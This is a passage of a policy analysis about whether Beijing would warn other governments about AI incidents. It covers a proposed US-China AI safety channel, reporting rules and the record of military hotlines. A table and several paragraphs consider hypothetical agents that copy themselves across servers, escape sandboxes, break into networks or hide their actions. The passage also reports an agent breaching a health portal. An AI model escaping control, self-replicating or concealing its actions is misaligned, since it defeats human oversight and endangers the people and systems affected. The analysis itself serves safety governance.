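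Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could work on safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, concluded that Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Chinese officials who agree with Cui would suspect that Washington might use a warning from Beijing against them.

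A useful warning would also reveal China's capabilities. To stop an agent, American engineers would need to know which software flaws it could exploit and how it avoided detection. Those details would show how advanced the model was, and perhaps which flaws the Chinese state had been keeping for its own hackers. Beijing could send a vaguer message, but it would be less useful and harder to believe.

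Blame at home could also affect the decision. If the developer was a careless start-up, the central government could punish its managers and the local officials who supervised it, as it punished officials in Zhengzhou. An accident at a company that Beijing had promoted as a national success would be more embarrassing. A foreign government might also publish the warning, and the Chinese public could then learn of the accident from abroad.

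### Which incidents Beijing would probably report

Whether Beijing would tell another government depends mainly on whether that government would notice the incident, whether it might retaliate, and whether it could help. The outcomes below are judgements, since there is no known Chinese AI incident to test them against.

| Incident | Main reason to warn | Main reason for silence | Likely outcome if Beijing knows |
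|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is active in an American power network | Washington might take it for an attack | Chip controls | Early warning |
| An agent is copying itself between servers in several countries | Only foreign companies can shut down many of the machines | Revealing what the model can do | Warning, perhaps after a failed attempt to stop it alone |
| An agent copied a foreign company's files and left | The victim may trace it | The victim may never notice | Silence until somebody asks |
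| An AI failure cuts off electricity in a Chinese city | Foreign companies may use the same model | Blame at home | Admission of the power cut, but not of its cause |
| A military AI system nearly fires on a foreign aircraft | The other side may have seen it | Military secrecy | Silence unless the other side protests |
| An agent escapes its sandbox but does no damage | Others could learn from it | Nobody outside knows | Silence |

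Self-interest therefore gives Beijing a good reason to tell other governments about the most dangerous incidents while they are still under way. It gives Beijing much less reason to disclose near misses and failures inside China, which other governments would want to know about because their own developers might be about to make the same mistake. If a Chinese company discovered that a common training method made agents hide their actions, a prompt warning could prevent accidents elsewhere, but China would be embarrassed and foreign developers would get most of the benefit.

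Self-interest also does not guarantee a timely warning. An official who hopes the engineers will regain control within an hour has a reason to wait, as Qixia's leaders waited for the miners to be rescued. Beijing could also issue a warning and then not share the details, as the WHO found in January 2020.

### What Beijing would have to know first

The central government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Its interests also differ from those of the company where the accident happened. A diplomat might want to prevent a crisis with Washington, while the company's managers are more worried about fines and customers.

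If the Chengdu company in the earlier example classed the break-in as major, the national CAC would know within five hours of the discovery. The CAC would then have to inform whoever runs the channel, and no published rule sets a deadline for that. But if the 2025 rules do not cover harm that occurs only abroad, the company might not have to tell Beijing about the kind of accident most likely to alarm Washington.

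In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate article, Lee and Hedlin argue that companies in both countries do not currently supply the information such a channel would need. China has the legal power to demand it but divides responsibility among the CAC, the industry ministry, the main economic planning body and other agencies. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot force a company to open its models or logs. If Washington asked about a suspicious intrusion, Chinese officials might only be able to repeat the company's explanation.

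Lee and Hedlin's complaint is a little too broad, since the 2025 rules require Chinese companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents. It applies more strongly to the United States, where no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary agreement that leading American developers signed with Trump in September does not require reports to regulators or set deadlines. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

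News of an AI accident can travel slowly even between allies. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the public did not learn of it until September. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should report accidents faster than American companies do.

Because companies may not tell their own governments about incidents, Washington and Beijing may use the channel mostly to ask questions. An American official would report a strange intrusion and ask whether a Chinese AI agent was responsible, and Beijing would question the developers. The channel would still be useful if someone in Beijing answered.

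### The record of military hotlines

Chinese officials have sometimes refused to answer calls during a crisis. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats tried for hours to reach senior Chinese officials by telephone without success, although a direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998.

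In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course, but only after the Pentagon announced its presence. When an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

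The balloon is a useful precedent for an AI agent that strays abroad. If China's explanation was true, a warning before the balloon reached American territory might have prevented much of the quarrel, but no such warning is publicly known. China gave its explanation only after the balloon was discovered, when American officials had little reason to believe it.

The two refusals probably had different causes. In 2001 officials may not have dared to speak before their leaders had agreed on a position. In 2023 Beijing used the refusal to express anger. The first problem would be easier to solve for AI, because the two governments could authorise a technical office to exchange basic facts without waiting for a political decision. That office could not help if the leadership wanted to stay silent in protest.

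China has also cut off routine military talks to show displeasure. It suspended meetings on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in April 2024 and have since taken place twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A separate military group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports. At the September summit, the governments promised a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

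Sceptics can fairly say that these contacts depend on good relations and so fail when they are most needed. The AI channel may be especially vulnerable because Bessent and He also run the trade negotiations. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if open conflict over tariffs and chips resumes, either side could suspend the AI talks as well.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular exchanges about minor failures would at least show which office answers and how long it takes. They would also make a call less alarming, because an official who has already reported ten small incidents can report another without seeming to admit to a disaster. The interruption of the military talks in 2022 shows that such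 a habit can be broken, but the talks eventually resumed.

### Chinese arguments for openness

Some influential Chinese commentators want more than a telephone line. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, called for the November talks to settle which incidents the governments must report, how quickly and with what information. It also called for consequences for failing to report. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that there had been too little time in September for specific questions. The commentary is not official policy, but the state broadcaster would be unlikely to publicise such a demand if the leadership firmly opposed it.

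Xiao Qian, a deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argued in September that China and the United States could cooperate on AI safety in practical ways while still competing. Her article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), called it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

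Zeng Yi made the broadest case for openness in his *Study Times* article of 30 September. He argued that nobody should develop or deploy AI more intelligent than humans until it was guaranteed to be controllable. He wanted people to stay involved whenever an AI system improved itself, and countries to agree on "safety red lines". He also argued that officials should prepare for a crisis instead of "passively responding" after one. He warned that an AI disaster like Chernobyl would eventually happen if the world continued to "cover up problems with information silos".

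Zeng addressed that warning to the world and did not accuse any Chinese company of a cover-up. Colville thinks the article may show the Party beginning to take catastrophic risks from AI more seriously. The article's readers include the local officials who would have to decide whether to pass on bad news. Zeng gave them an argument for doing so, but he could not protect their careers if they did.
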